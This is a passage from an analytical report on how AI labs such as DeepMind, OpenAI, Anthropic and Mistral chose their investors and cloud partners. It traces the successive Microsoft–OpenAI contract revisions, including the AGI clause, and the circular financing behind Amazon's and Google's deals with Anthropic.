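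In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini model for "all lawful use", including classified work. It also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to reporting cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes trying to limit the deal by sending Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. By this account, Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it before Google signed. Some employees protested, but Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that workers had less leverage over such decisions than they once did.

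It is hard to tell whether Google overrode Hassabis or persuaded him. His public reasons are consistent with a real change of mind, but the head of a subsidiary would be expected to give them anyway. Either way, the 2014 promise gave nobody outside Google the power to enforce it.

Google has since moved more of DeepMind's authority to itself. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman. Google described this as an expanded role in science and long-term strategy, but three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the change shifted power from London to Google's headquarters in California. News broke later that month that Google would move a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbyists.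 DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) mentions concern inside the company that the team would become less independent.

The sale did, however, give Hassabis what he wanted financially. In January 2026, he said he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning revenue, for example from advertising. OpenAI was then testing advertisements and projecting a $14 billion loss for the year, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

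### OpenAI's choice between Amazon and Microsoft in 2016

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later sued it, arguing that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The lawsuit made years of private email public. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents and warned that they are a partial record, which Musk's side selected to support his claims.

OpenAI's first cloud provider was Amazon. According to a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, the terms were $10 million for $50 million of computing, and the contract was due for renewal that September. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wanted to win OpenAI as a customer. In September, Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI with Musk as co-chair, told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft over three years, and asked whether Musk had any reason to object.

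Musk replied that he slightly preferred Nadella to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, but hated Microsoft's marketing department. When he asked what had gone wrong with Amazon, Altman complained about its contract terms, "especially on marketing commits", and added that its technology wasn't that good anyway.

By September Microsoft was offering $60 million of computing for $10 million, plus a chance for OpenAI to influence what Microsoft put in its cloud, according to a message in The Verge's *Inside Elon Musk's messy breakup with OpenAI* (2024). On those figures a dollar bought six dollars of computing from Microsoft and five from Amazon, a modest difference. The emails focus more on publicity. Musk accepted a revised proposal and wrote, in a message GeekWire published, that not appearing to work for Microsoft's marketing department would be worth far more than $50 million.

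Microsoft, for its part, hoped to buy publicity. Its slides mentioned a "halo effect" for its new cloud chips and a chance to reach developers and start-ups. The two sides were therefore bargaining mainly over OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI made Azure its primary cloud, and in November 2016 the companies announced the partnership with a blog post about democratising AI. In the emails that GeekWire quotes from that year, neither Altman nor Musk worries that Microsoft might become a competitor, although it had its own large AI research group.

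In the August emails, Altman had already negotiated an offer before he asked for Musk's opinion, which was mild. According to Windows Central, a later court document states that Musk "expressed a preference" for leaving Amazon and then helped arrange the supply from Microsoft, which makes him sound like the instigator.

### How OpenAI came to accept Microsoft's terms in 2019

OpenAI soon needed far more computing power than these discounts covered. In 2017 it wanted to train a system to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2, and Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips. Altman put the cost at roughly $300 million at list prices. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, thought the publicity would help Azure but refused to "take a complete bath" for it. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI rented the computing power from Google.

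Musk measured OpenAI against Google and had told his colleagues that they needed billions of dollars to be relevant beside it. OpenAI was still willing to buy from Google, its chief rival, when it needed a lot of compute quickly. The deal covered only one project, which limited the risk. Google earned revenue from renting servers to OpenAI but did not gain an ownership stake.

Another possible source of money was Tesla, Musk's car company. OpenAI said in a March 2024 blog post, described by Fortune (2024), that Musk had tried to make the lab part of Tesla. In a later post, OpenAI said that talks about a for-profit structure ended when it refused to give him full control. OpenAI wrote both accounts while he was suing it. Musk's own emails support the claim that the lab needed billions, but the explanation for refusing him depends more on OpenAI's own account.

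By January 2018 OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft was close to failing. One Microsoft executive couldn't find anyone at the company to sponsor a larger deal. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips used to train AI). Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. But OpenAI's staff had been visiting Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters, and Scott worried that OpenAI would move to Amazon and criticise Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as it left. These details come from an email thread that lawyers showed the jury in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, as reported in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026).

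The emails show how much OpenAI gained from being able to leave. Several of Microsoft's senior technical people doubted the research, but they kept discussing what OpenAI might say about Microsoft if it moved to Amazon's cloud. Concern about Google finally persuaded Microsoft to invest. In June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after comparing Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. Nadella forwarded the message to his finance chief to explain the investment. In a deposition years later, Nadella added that he and Scott had judged OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives. That may be true, but ChatGPT's success also made this reason easier to remember.

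OpenAI's side of the 2019 decision is less well documented. In its announcement that July, OpenAI said it needed capital for computing power and preferred to license some of its technology to Microsoft, because building a product to cover the cost would change its focus. For $1 billion, Microsoft received exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, a commercial licence to its technology and approval rights over major decisions.

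Three years earlier, OpenAI's co-chair had objected to looking like part of a supplier's advertising, but the lab now accepted much stronger ties for twenty times as much money. Exclusivity was probably the biggest concession, because OpenAI could no longer threaten to move to Amazon.

### Anthropic's first backers

Dario Amodei and his colleagues, who had seen that deal from inside OpenAI, left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Their first investors did not sell cloud computing. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million round in May 2021, had spent years funding research into the dangers of advanced AI and had also invested in DeepMind. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a large donor to similar research, took part, as did Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Anthropic said at the time that it would use the money for research on more reliable and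 steerable AI systems.

No venture fund or cloud company led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, though Anthropic had taken money from both within two years. This suggests that agreement with the mission mattered to the founders. People who already worried about AI may also have been the easiest to persuade, since Anthropic had no product.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's next funding round in April 2022. The round raised $580 million, about $500 million of it from FTX and people close to it. Anthropic's announcement said the money would help build the infrastructure for large-scale safety experiments. In a 2024 podcast interview, Amodei said that Bankman-Fried was enthusiastic about AI and cared about its safety, but that there were enough warning signs that Anthropic gave him non-voting shares and kept him off the board.

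By then a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, which gave Amodei an incentive to recall having doubts. The terms of the investment are better evidence of those doubts than his recollection. An investor who supplied most of a round would normally expect some say in the company, but Bankman-Fried got none. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, its creditors were left with a valuable stake that carried no power over Anthropic. The founders could infer very little about Bankman-Fried's honesty from the fact that he shared their concerns.

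The collapse also removed Anthropic's richest sympathetic backer just as its computing bills were rising. Around that time, Google reportedly invested about $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%. In February 2023 Anthropic named Google its preferred cloud provider, and three days later Google announced Bard, a chatbot that would compete with Claude. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, over five times the first two rounds combined. Anthropic made Amazon its primary cloud provider and promised to train models on Amazon's chips.

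Anthropic had now accepted two investors with AI products of their own. It gave neither exclusivity, and it said Amazon's minority stake would not change its governance. It also had a second large cloud company with a reason to keep it as a customer, an advantage OpenAI had signed away in 2019.

### Mistral and ASML

Mistral, which former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023, found a corporate investor that doesn't sell AI models or cloud services. The chip-equipment maker ASML paid €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11%, as part of a €1.7 billion round in September 2025 that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. ASML's chief financial officer also took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, a role ASML described as advisory.

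That summer, the press reported that Mistral was in talks with MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, and that Apple executives had discussed buying the company. Several of Mistral's existing venture investors joined the funding round, as did Nvidia.

The only reasons on record are the companies' own statements, and there are no court records to check them against. Mistral said the round reaffirmed its independence, and both companies talked about using Mistral's models to improve ASML's machines. Choosing ASML makes sense for a company that sells itself as a European alternative to American AI. Having an American cloud company or a Gulf fund as its largest new shareholder would have weakened that pitch and made Mistral less appealing to European governments, which probably would have hurt its sales.

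In the earlier payoff formula, k is close to zero for ASML because Mistral takes almost no business from it. ASML has some interest in steering Mistral towards industrial engineering, where ASML is a customer. ASML doesn't sell compute, so it can't overcharge Mistral for it, but it also couldn't solve Mistral's compute problem. Mistral still had to spend its cash on chips and data centres. The sum was also small by industry standards, under 2% of what OpenAI announced five months later.

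### Which criteria survived

| Decision | Alternatives | Reasons on record at the time | Reasons given later | What the lab gave up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind and Google, 2014 | Facebook, Musk, independence | Ethics board, no military use | Less fundraising | Ownership of the company |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2016 | Renewal with Amazon | Fewer marketing duties, better technology | Musk's preference | Azure as primary cloud, some publicity |
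| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 | Amazon, Google, earlier a merger with Tesla | Capital for compute without building a product | Refusal to give Musk control | Exclusivity, a licence, approval rights |
| Anthropic's rounds, 2021–2022 | Venture funds, cloud companies | Money for safety research | Bankman-Fried's interest in AI safety | Shares, but no vote for Bankman-Fried |
| Mistral and ASML, 2025 | MGX, existing investors | Independence, engineering work with ASML | None | About 11%, an advisory seat |

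Labs held on to access to compute, or to the money for it, longer than any other criterion. Speed hardly appears in the records, unless Hassabis's wish to stop fundraising counts. Labs were quickest to drop the requirement that a investor or partner have no competing product. OpenAI rented servers from Google in 2017, and Anthropic took Google's money around the time Google was preparing its own chatbot. Mistral avoided this conflict in 2025, but it was raising a sum that a company outside the AI business could afford.

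Labs could rely on investors who shared their mission only while the sums were small. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried could pay for Anthropic's first two years, but nobody known mainly for worrying about AI could have paid for what followed. The cloud companies that did pay had their own businesses to protect.

Founders have tried hard to keep control, but in different ways. OpenAI refused to let Musk run it and later gave Microsoft approval rights over major decisions. Anthropic withheld voting rights from its largest early investor. DeepMind's founders sold all the voting shares to Google and relied on its promises. Publicly, the promise on military use held for about eleven years, so it had some value. But when Google wanted to change its policy, DeepMind's founders had no votes to cast against the change.

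## Microsoft and OpenAI: a partner that became a competitor

OpenAI gave Microsoft a set of contractual rights instead of selling itself as DeepMind did, and the two companies have renegotiated those rights ever since. Until 2023 the changes tied OpenAI more closely to Microsoft. From 2025 they loosened the tie, because by then OpenAI could find other suppliers and Microsoft wanted things only OpenAI could grant, such as a longer licence.

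### Three investments

In 2019, OpenAI gave Microsoft exclusivity, a licence and approval rights in return for a $1 billion investment, but it limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

The investment changed what Microsoft was willing to build. In 2017 it had refused Musk's request for 10,000 servers because of the cost, but in May 2020 it announced a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips, built for OpenAI alone. That September it took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time. OpenAI could still sell access to GPT-3, but only Microsoft could access the underlying model and build it into its own products.

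Microsoft made a second, unannounced investment in 2021, which press reports later put at $2 billion. The third and largest investment, reportedly $10 billion, came in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. These reports are consistent with Microsoft's accounts, which list total funding commitments of $13 billion. Microsoft had paid $11.6 billion of that by September 2025, according to a filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025). Semafor reported in November 2023 that much of the $10 billion was computing rather than cash, so some of Microsoft's investment returned to it as cloud revenue.

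The 2023 agreement made Azure the exclusive cloud for all of OpenAI's research and products. According to press reports, it also entitled Microsoft to 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and 49% after that, up to a limit. The companies were already deep in talks by October 2022, before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be, so OpenAI did much of its bargaining while it had large computing bills and little revenue. This may explain why a lab with the industry's fastest-growing product agreed to terms that look so generous to Microsoft.

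OpenAI also paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and Microsoft paid OpenAI about 20% of what it earned from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, according to KnowTechie. Storyboard18's *Leaked papers reveal scale of OpenAI’s payments to Microsoft* reports that Microsoft received $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.8 million in the first nine months of 2025. A source told TechCrunch that these figures were net of what Microsoft paid OpenAI, so OpenAI's own payments were larger.

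### The AGI clause

In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI mentioned licensing only its "pre-AGI" technology. The founders wanted to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) from serving one company's interests, so they excluded it from Microsoft's licence. OpenAI later explained on its website that its board would decide when the lab had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's commercial rights covered only technology developed before then.

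The full contract has never become public, and accounts of the clause differ. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration. Wired reported in June 2025 that the companies had added a second test in 2023 for "sufficient AGI", defined as a system able to earn a set amount of profit, and that Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had met it. The Information put the amount at about $100 billion. If Fortune and Wired are both right, OpenAI's board could withhold new AGI technology by itself, but Microsoft had a say over the profit test.

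Under the clause, Microsoft's best outcome was a model just short of what OpenAI's board would call AGI. Microsoft benefited as OpenAI's models improved, but once the board declared one of them AGI, Microsoft could lose access to the best technology it had paid for. Its interests therefore aligned with OpenAI's at most levels of success and diverged at the highest, where OpenAI's mission mattered most.

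The threat became more useful to OpenAI as its models improved, but carrying it out would have been dangerous. Microsoft would almost certainly have sued, and in 2023 it also ran the computers OpenAI needed to serve its customers. So the clause was more valuable to OpenAI as a concession to offer in negotiations than as a way out of the contract.

### Microsoft prepares to manage without OpenAI

OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman in November 2023, which showed Microsoft how little control it had over a company it relied on. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, to run a new AI division. Its annual report that July listed OpenAI as a competitor, both in AI and in search advertising. (Microsoft also gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board that month, while regulators were examining the partnership.)

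An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that nothing had changed and that the companies had always expected to compete. That is believable, since businesses list competitors in annual reports mainly to warn shareholders about risks, and OpenAI had announced a search product only days earlier. The listing is good evidence that the two companies now wanted some of the same customers, but weak evidence of hostility.

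Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its latest annual report, no longer lists OpenAI as a competitor. The report's sections on competition no longer name any rival company, so the omission isn't a sign of reconciliation. The report refers instead to "other emerging competitors", many of which are "also current or potential partners".

Microsoft's own models were modest at first. In August 2025 it released a preview of MAI-1, trained on about 15,000 Nvidia chips. Its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI alone until October 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Suleyman announced a "superintelligence" team the following month. By June 2026 Microsoft was presenting its own frontier models, which *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described as a way to rely less on OpenAI.

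Microsoft also began buying from OpenAI's closest competitor. In September 2025 it let business customers choose Anthropic's Claude for some tasks in Copilot. Claude ran on Amazon's cloud at the time, so Microsoft was reportedly prepared to pay its biggest cloud competitor for an alternative to OpenAI. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) noted that Microsoft had since added Claude to more Copilot products.

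All of this strengthened Microsoft's negotiating position, because it could now refuse a bad offer. It also kept its licence to OpenAI's models while it built the alternatives, so it gave up very little by preparing to leave.

### OpenAI looks for other clouds

Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to get more compute than Microsoft would supply. In June 2024 it arranged to use data centres run by Oracle, a software and cloud company. The arrangement was formally an extension of Azure, so Microsoft kept its exclusivity.

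Microsoft formally gave up its exclusivity over OpenAI's new computing capacity on 21 January 2025, the day OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to build $500 billion of data centres with SoftBank, Oracle and others. Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal instead, so OpenAI could get new capacity elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to provide it. The rest of the contract, including the licence, the revenue sharing and Azure's exclusivity over OpenAI's API, would continue until 2030. An API lets another company's software use a model directly, and it is how most businesses build AI into their products.

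A right of first refusal is weaker than exclusivity, but it still discourages competitors. Another cloud company has to spend time and money preparing an offer, knowing that Microsoft can take the business anyway. OpenAI also has to reveal its plans to Microsoft each time it wants to grow.

Microsoft may not have minded losing some of this work. In March 2025 the investment bank TD Cowen linked Microsoft's withdrawal from several data centre projects to a decision not to support more of OpenAI's training. Training one lab's models takes huge capacity that may be hard to rent to others later. If TD Cowen was right, Microsoft preferred to let others take that risk while it kept the licence and its share of the revenue.

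OpenAI used its new freedom quickly. In March 2025 it agreed to buy $11.9 billion of computing from CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, and that summer it reached a deal with Google, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Once several suppliers had spare chips, Microsoft could no longer delay OpenAI's growth by refusing to build data centers. Microsoft could still affect what OpenAI bought and how OpenAI sold its models.

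### The Windsurf dispute

In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI tool for programmers, for about $3 billion. Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot, which does the same job. Microsoft's existing contract with OpenAI gave it access to OpenAI's intellectual property, which would apparently have included whatever OpenAI acquired with Windsurf. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that OpenAI didn't want Microsoft to have Windsurf's intellectual property and that the companies were in a standoff.

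The licence made acquisitions less valuable to OpenAI than to other buyers. OpenAI would have paid $3 billion for Windsurf and then shared the technology with Microsoft, which owned a competing product, whereas another buyer could have kept it to itself. Windsurf's founders also had reason to worry, because their work would have gone to a company they had been trying to beat.

OpenAI's exclusive period to complete the purchase ended in July without a deal. Google paid about $2.4 billion in a deal that included hiring Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers and licensing its technology. Another AI company, Cognition, bought what remained. Press accounts described the dispute with Microsoft as a major obstacle to OpenAI's purchase, though there may have been other reasons it failed. This is the clearest case of OpenAI losing something specific because of Microsoft's rights.

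The dispute also became part of a larger negotiation. Under pressure from other investors, OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a more conventional company, and it needed Microsoft's consent to do so. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI executives discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and asking regulators to review the contract. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft was ready to abandon the talks and rely on its existing rights until 2030.

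Microsoft was in the stronger position. If the talks failed, it would still have a contract it liked, and OpenAI would be stuck with a structure that its investors disliked. OpenAI could instead complain to regulators, which might take years, or declare that it had achieved AGI, which Microsoft would dispute.

### October 2025

The agreement that followed, which Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October, gave both companies much of what they wanted. Microsoft approved the restructuring and received about 27% of the new company, a stake it valued at $135 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft's share would have been 32.5%. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.

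OpenAI had in effect replaced a restriction on where it could buy compute with a promise to spend $250 billion with Microsoft. That suits a lab that expects to grow quickly, because OpenAI can buy anything beyond that amount from whoever offers the best price, whereas Microsoft previously had a claim on every extra dollar it spent on cloud computing. If OpenAI grows more slowly than it hopes, the new arrangement is worse for it, because exclusivity never obliged it to buy compute it didn't need, and the new commitment is five times its current annual revenue.

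Under the revised AGI clause, OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The announcement left out who would choose the panel and what test it would use. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran until 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This ended the exclusion that OpenAI had insisted on in 2019. OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the company, but it could no longer stop Microsoft, the largest outside shareholder, from using AGI in its products.

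If the panel had verified a declaration of AGI by OpenAI, Microsoft would still have lost its exclusive licence, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though the research access would expire in 2030 anyway. So OpenAI still had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, but neither could settle the question alone.

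Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI independently or with other companies, and to use OpenAI's intellectual property to do so. Before any AGI declaration, models built with that intellectual property would have to stay within limits on computing power, but the companies described those limits as much larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. OpenAI had therefore agreed to license its technology for seven years to a company that could use it to compete directly with OpenAI.

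In return, OpenAI could develop products with other companies and sell to American national security agencies through any cloud. It could also release some models with open weights, which anyone may download and run. Microsoft's licence excluded OpenAI's consumer devices, which mattered because OpenAI had agreed in May to buy a hardware start-up for about $6.5 billion. The announcement contained no similar exception for software companies that OpenAI might buy, so it doesn't appear to have solved the problem that arose over Windsurf.

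### Amazon and the April 2026 revision

The October agreement lasted six months. In February 2026 OpenAI made Amazon the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents, as part of the deal in which Amazon promised $50 billion. OpenAI also said it would use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips.

Under the October terms, OpenAI could offer most products on any cloud, but its API products had to stay on Azure. A platform that lets businesses build and run agents is hard to classify under these terms, because it is a product in its own right but constantly calls OpenAI's models. According to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft hinted that it might challenge the Amazon deal but took no legal action. A lawsuit would have set Microsoft against OpenAI, which it partly owned, and winning might have cost OpenAI $50 billion.

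The companies settled the matter with another revision on 27 April. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI could therefore give Amazon or Google similar rights to its models. New products must still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support them, but the announcement includes no minimum length for Azure's head start. OpenAI could apparently launch on Amazon's cloud soon afterwards and still comply.

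Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft until 2030, whatever its technology achieves, up to an undisclosed total. The rate remains 20%, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026).

That cap weakens Microsoft's interest in OpenAI's growth. Until OpenAI reaches it, Microsoft receives about 20 cents of every dollar of OpenAI's sales, on top of any gain in its OpenAI shares. After that, the revenue-share payments stop, and Microsoft benefits from OpenAI's sales growth only through its stake and its cloud sales. Meanwhile, Microsoft's own AI products will keep competing with OpenAI's for the same customers.

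Investors seem to have thought Microsoft gave up more than it gained. Its shares fell about 3% on the news, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. A single day's price changes may have other causes, but these are consistent with the new terms, which let Amazon and Google sell OpenAI's models.

The April terms still appear to be in force. Microsoft's annual report, dated 29 July 2026, mentions only the October and April changes, and confirms that the company still receives a revenue share and holds rights to OpenAI's technology. In July, Malik reported the non-exclusive licence as new, but the terms match those from April. At the end of October, 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still listed the $250 billion of Azure purchases among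 OpenAI's plans.

| Version | Where OpenAI can buy compute | Where it can sell | Microsoft's licence | Revenue share | Effect of AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2023 | Azure only | API only on Azure | Technology before AGI | Both companies pay | Ends Microsoft's rights to new technology |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere if Microsoft declines | API only on Azure | Until 2030, before AGI | Both companies pay | Unchanged |
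| October 2025 | Anywhere, with $250 billion promised to Azure | API only on Azure, most other products anywhere | Models and products until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until a panel verifies AGI | Ends exclusivity, revenue share and research rights |
| April 2026 | Anywhere, Azure commitment continues | Anywhere, but first on Azure | Models and products until 2032, non-exclusive | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030, up to a cap | None on the revenue share |

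The April announcement doesn't mention the panel or Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods. A verified declaration of AGI may therefore still end those rights before 2030. If so, that is the only remaining effect of the clause OpenAI once relied on to keep Microsoft from getting AGI.

### Did exclusivity hold OpenAI back?

OpenAI lost Windsurf at least partly because of Microsoft's licence, and its deal with Amazon was legally uncertain for two months. Lost sales are harder to measure. Until April, OpenAI could offer its API through only one large cloud company, Microsoft, whereas Anthropic gets about 44% of its revenue through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces. Many businesses prefer to buy from the cloud company they already use, so OpenAI probably lost some of them to Anthropic.

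The comparison has limits. OpenAI earns much of its money from ChatGPT subscribers who don't care whose servers it runs on. Anthropic also pays the cloud companies for the sales they bring in, so OpenAI would have kept only part of any extra revenue.

OpenAI also probably couldn't have got the money in 2019 without agreeing to exclusivity. Donations had fallen short, and the emails published so far contain no competing offer from Amazon, though it may have made one. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and the models behind ChatGPT on Microsoft's machines. Without them, it would have had to find another company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research with no obvious product.

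The case against exclusivity is much stronger for the years after ChatGPT. By 2024 OpenAI could raise billions from other investors, and Oracle, CoreWeave and Google were all willing to supply it with computing power. The original terms may have been fair when nobody else was offering the money, but OpenAI remained bound by them for years after it had alternatives. Ending exclusivity after three or four years, or once OpenAI's revenue passed a set level, would have protected Microsoft's early investment while restricting OpenAI less. Microsoft might have refused such a limit or asked for a larger share of the profits in exchange.

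### What Microsoft got for its money

*Microsoft's OpenAI Bet Pays Off With $30B Revenue Windfall In Two Years* (Nayar, 2026) reports that Microsoft earned about $30 billion of revenue connected with OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. Nayar concludes that Microsoft recovered more than twice its $13 billion investment, but this counts revenue without subtracting what Microsoft spent on chips and electricity to earn it. At the 30% margin used in the earlier examples, $30 billion of revenue would leave $9 billion of profit, which is less than the investment. OpenAI also spent $23 billion renting Azure over the same period, and up to about half of that could have come from Microsoft's own investment.

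The shares are better evidence that the investment paid off. At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, a stake of about 23% would be worth roughly $285 billion. Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion, according to CentrumXP, which took the figure from the 2026 annual report. Microsoft couldn't sell so many shares at once without lowering the price, but even if they lost nine-tenths of their value, the stake would be worth more than twice what Microsoft paid.

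Little of this gain appears in Microsoft's profits, because Microsoft accounts for its stake by recording its share of OpenAI's losses. That share was $1.5 billion in the 2024 financial year and $4.8 billion in 2025. In 2026 Microsoft recorded a gain of $6.5 billion, mostly a one-off effect of OpenAI's restructuring, so the gains and losses over the three years almost cancel out. *Microsoft logs $3.2B from Anthropic investment, but OpenAI was a mixed bag* (Bort, 2026) reports that in the three months to June 2026, Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its much newer stake in Anthropic and a $600 million loss on OpenAI. The accounting method also explains this odd result, since the loss needn't mean that OpenAI's shares had become less valuable.

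Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI has grown quickly since then. It averaged about $6 billion a quarter in the year to June 2026, for a total of $24.1 billion, and reached $10 billion in the next quarter. Bishop pointed out that this was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface computers. At OpenAI's current sales, a 20% revenue share would be about $2.5 billion a quarter, so most of the $10 billion was probably payment for computing.

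That gives OpenAI some power over Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent* took its estimate from Bloomberg and linked this dependence to Satya Nadella's recent warnings that a few AI labs could capture the value of whole industries. Yet on the day of the filing that disclosed the $24.1 billion, a Microsoft executive told staff to use OpenAI's model by default, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. Microsoft can promote its own models and Anthropic's to its customers, but it can't easily replace OpenAI as a buyer of compute. As of June 2026, business customers had contracted to pay Microsoft $678 billion in future years, and OpenAI's $250 billion promise equals more than a third of that. Microsoft had by then signed leases worth $329.1 billion, mostly for data centres that had yet to open, and it will owe most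 of that rent even if OpenAI can't pay its bills.

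## Investors that sell labs their chips and cloud services

Microsoft got back part of its investment in OpenAI as cloud revenue. Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Nvidia have since made similar but larger deals. Critics call this circular financing because a supplier gives money to a customer who spends it on the supplier's products. Anthropic's deals are the easiest to examine because it has published several of the contracts.

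### How an investment returns as sales

Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for new shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on that company's cloud. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue. At the 30% margin used in earlier examples, it spends $7 billion on the chips, buildings and electricity the lab uses. It ends up with $10 billion of shares at a net cost of $7 billion in cash.

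The company's accounts look even better because it lists the shares as an asset, so buying them doesn't reduce its profit, while the sales add $3 billion. If the lab's next investors pay a higher price, the company can report a gain on its shares. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and $12.3 billion of that came from revaluing its holdings after a funding round. The revaluation brought Amazon no cash, and a fall in Anthropic's share price would produce a loss in the same way.

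A supplier with a higher margin gets a bigger discount on a lab's shares. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so if a lab spent $10 billion of Nvidia's investment on Nvidia's chips, the shares would in effect cost Nvidia $2.5 billion.

But the discount exists only if the investment produces sales that the supplier wouldn't otherwise have made. During a shortage, the supplier could have sold the same chips to somebody else and earned the $3 billion anyway, so it has really paid the full $10 billion for its shares. Suppliers gain most from financing customers when chips are plentiful, or when they want a lab to use their chips instead of a competitor's. Amazon and Google both have the second motive, because they design chips that compete with Nvidia's.

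A lab that takes a supplier's investment and spends it on that supplier's chips or cloud services has in effect paid for compute with shares. This suits a lab that can't raise cash elsewhere, but if the supplier charges more than its competitors, the lab gives up extra shares to cover the difference. Labs also usually promise to buy far more than the supplier invests, and must find the rest of the money themselves. If the lab fails, the supplier could be left with both worthless shares and an unused data centre.

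### Amazon's and Google's terms

In April 2026, Amazon paid about $5 billion for non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Amazon could invest up to $20 billion more.

Most of that further money comes with conditions. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports, based on the prospectus, that $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for compute capacity. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, reports, based on Amazon's quarterly report, that Amazon has to meet the milestones by delivering compute. It also mentions a separate option for Amazon to invest up to $5 billion. On either reading, the financing becomes available as the computing capacity does,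 which is roughly when Anthropic's bills from Amazon go up.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free Anthropic notes. If it hasn't converted them into shares when they fall due, it can deduct the debt from payments it owes Anthropic under other contracts. Amazon has little reason to do so today, because it valued the notes at $146.2 billion in September, almost 24 times the original loan (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding it Up*, 2026). But if Anthropic collapsed, the deduction might let Amazon recover its money while other creditors waited.

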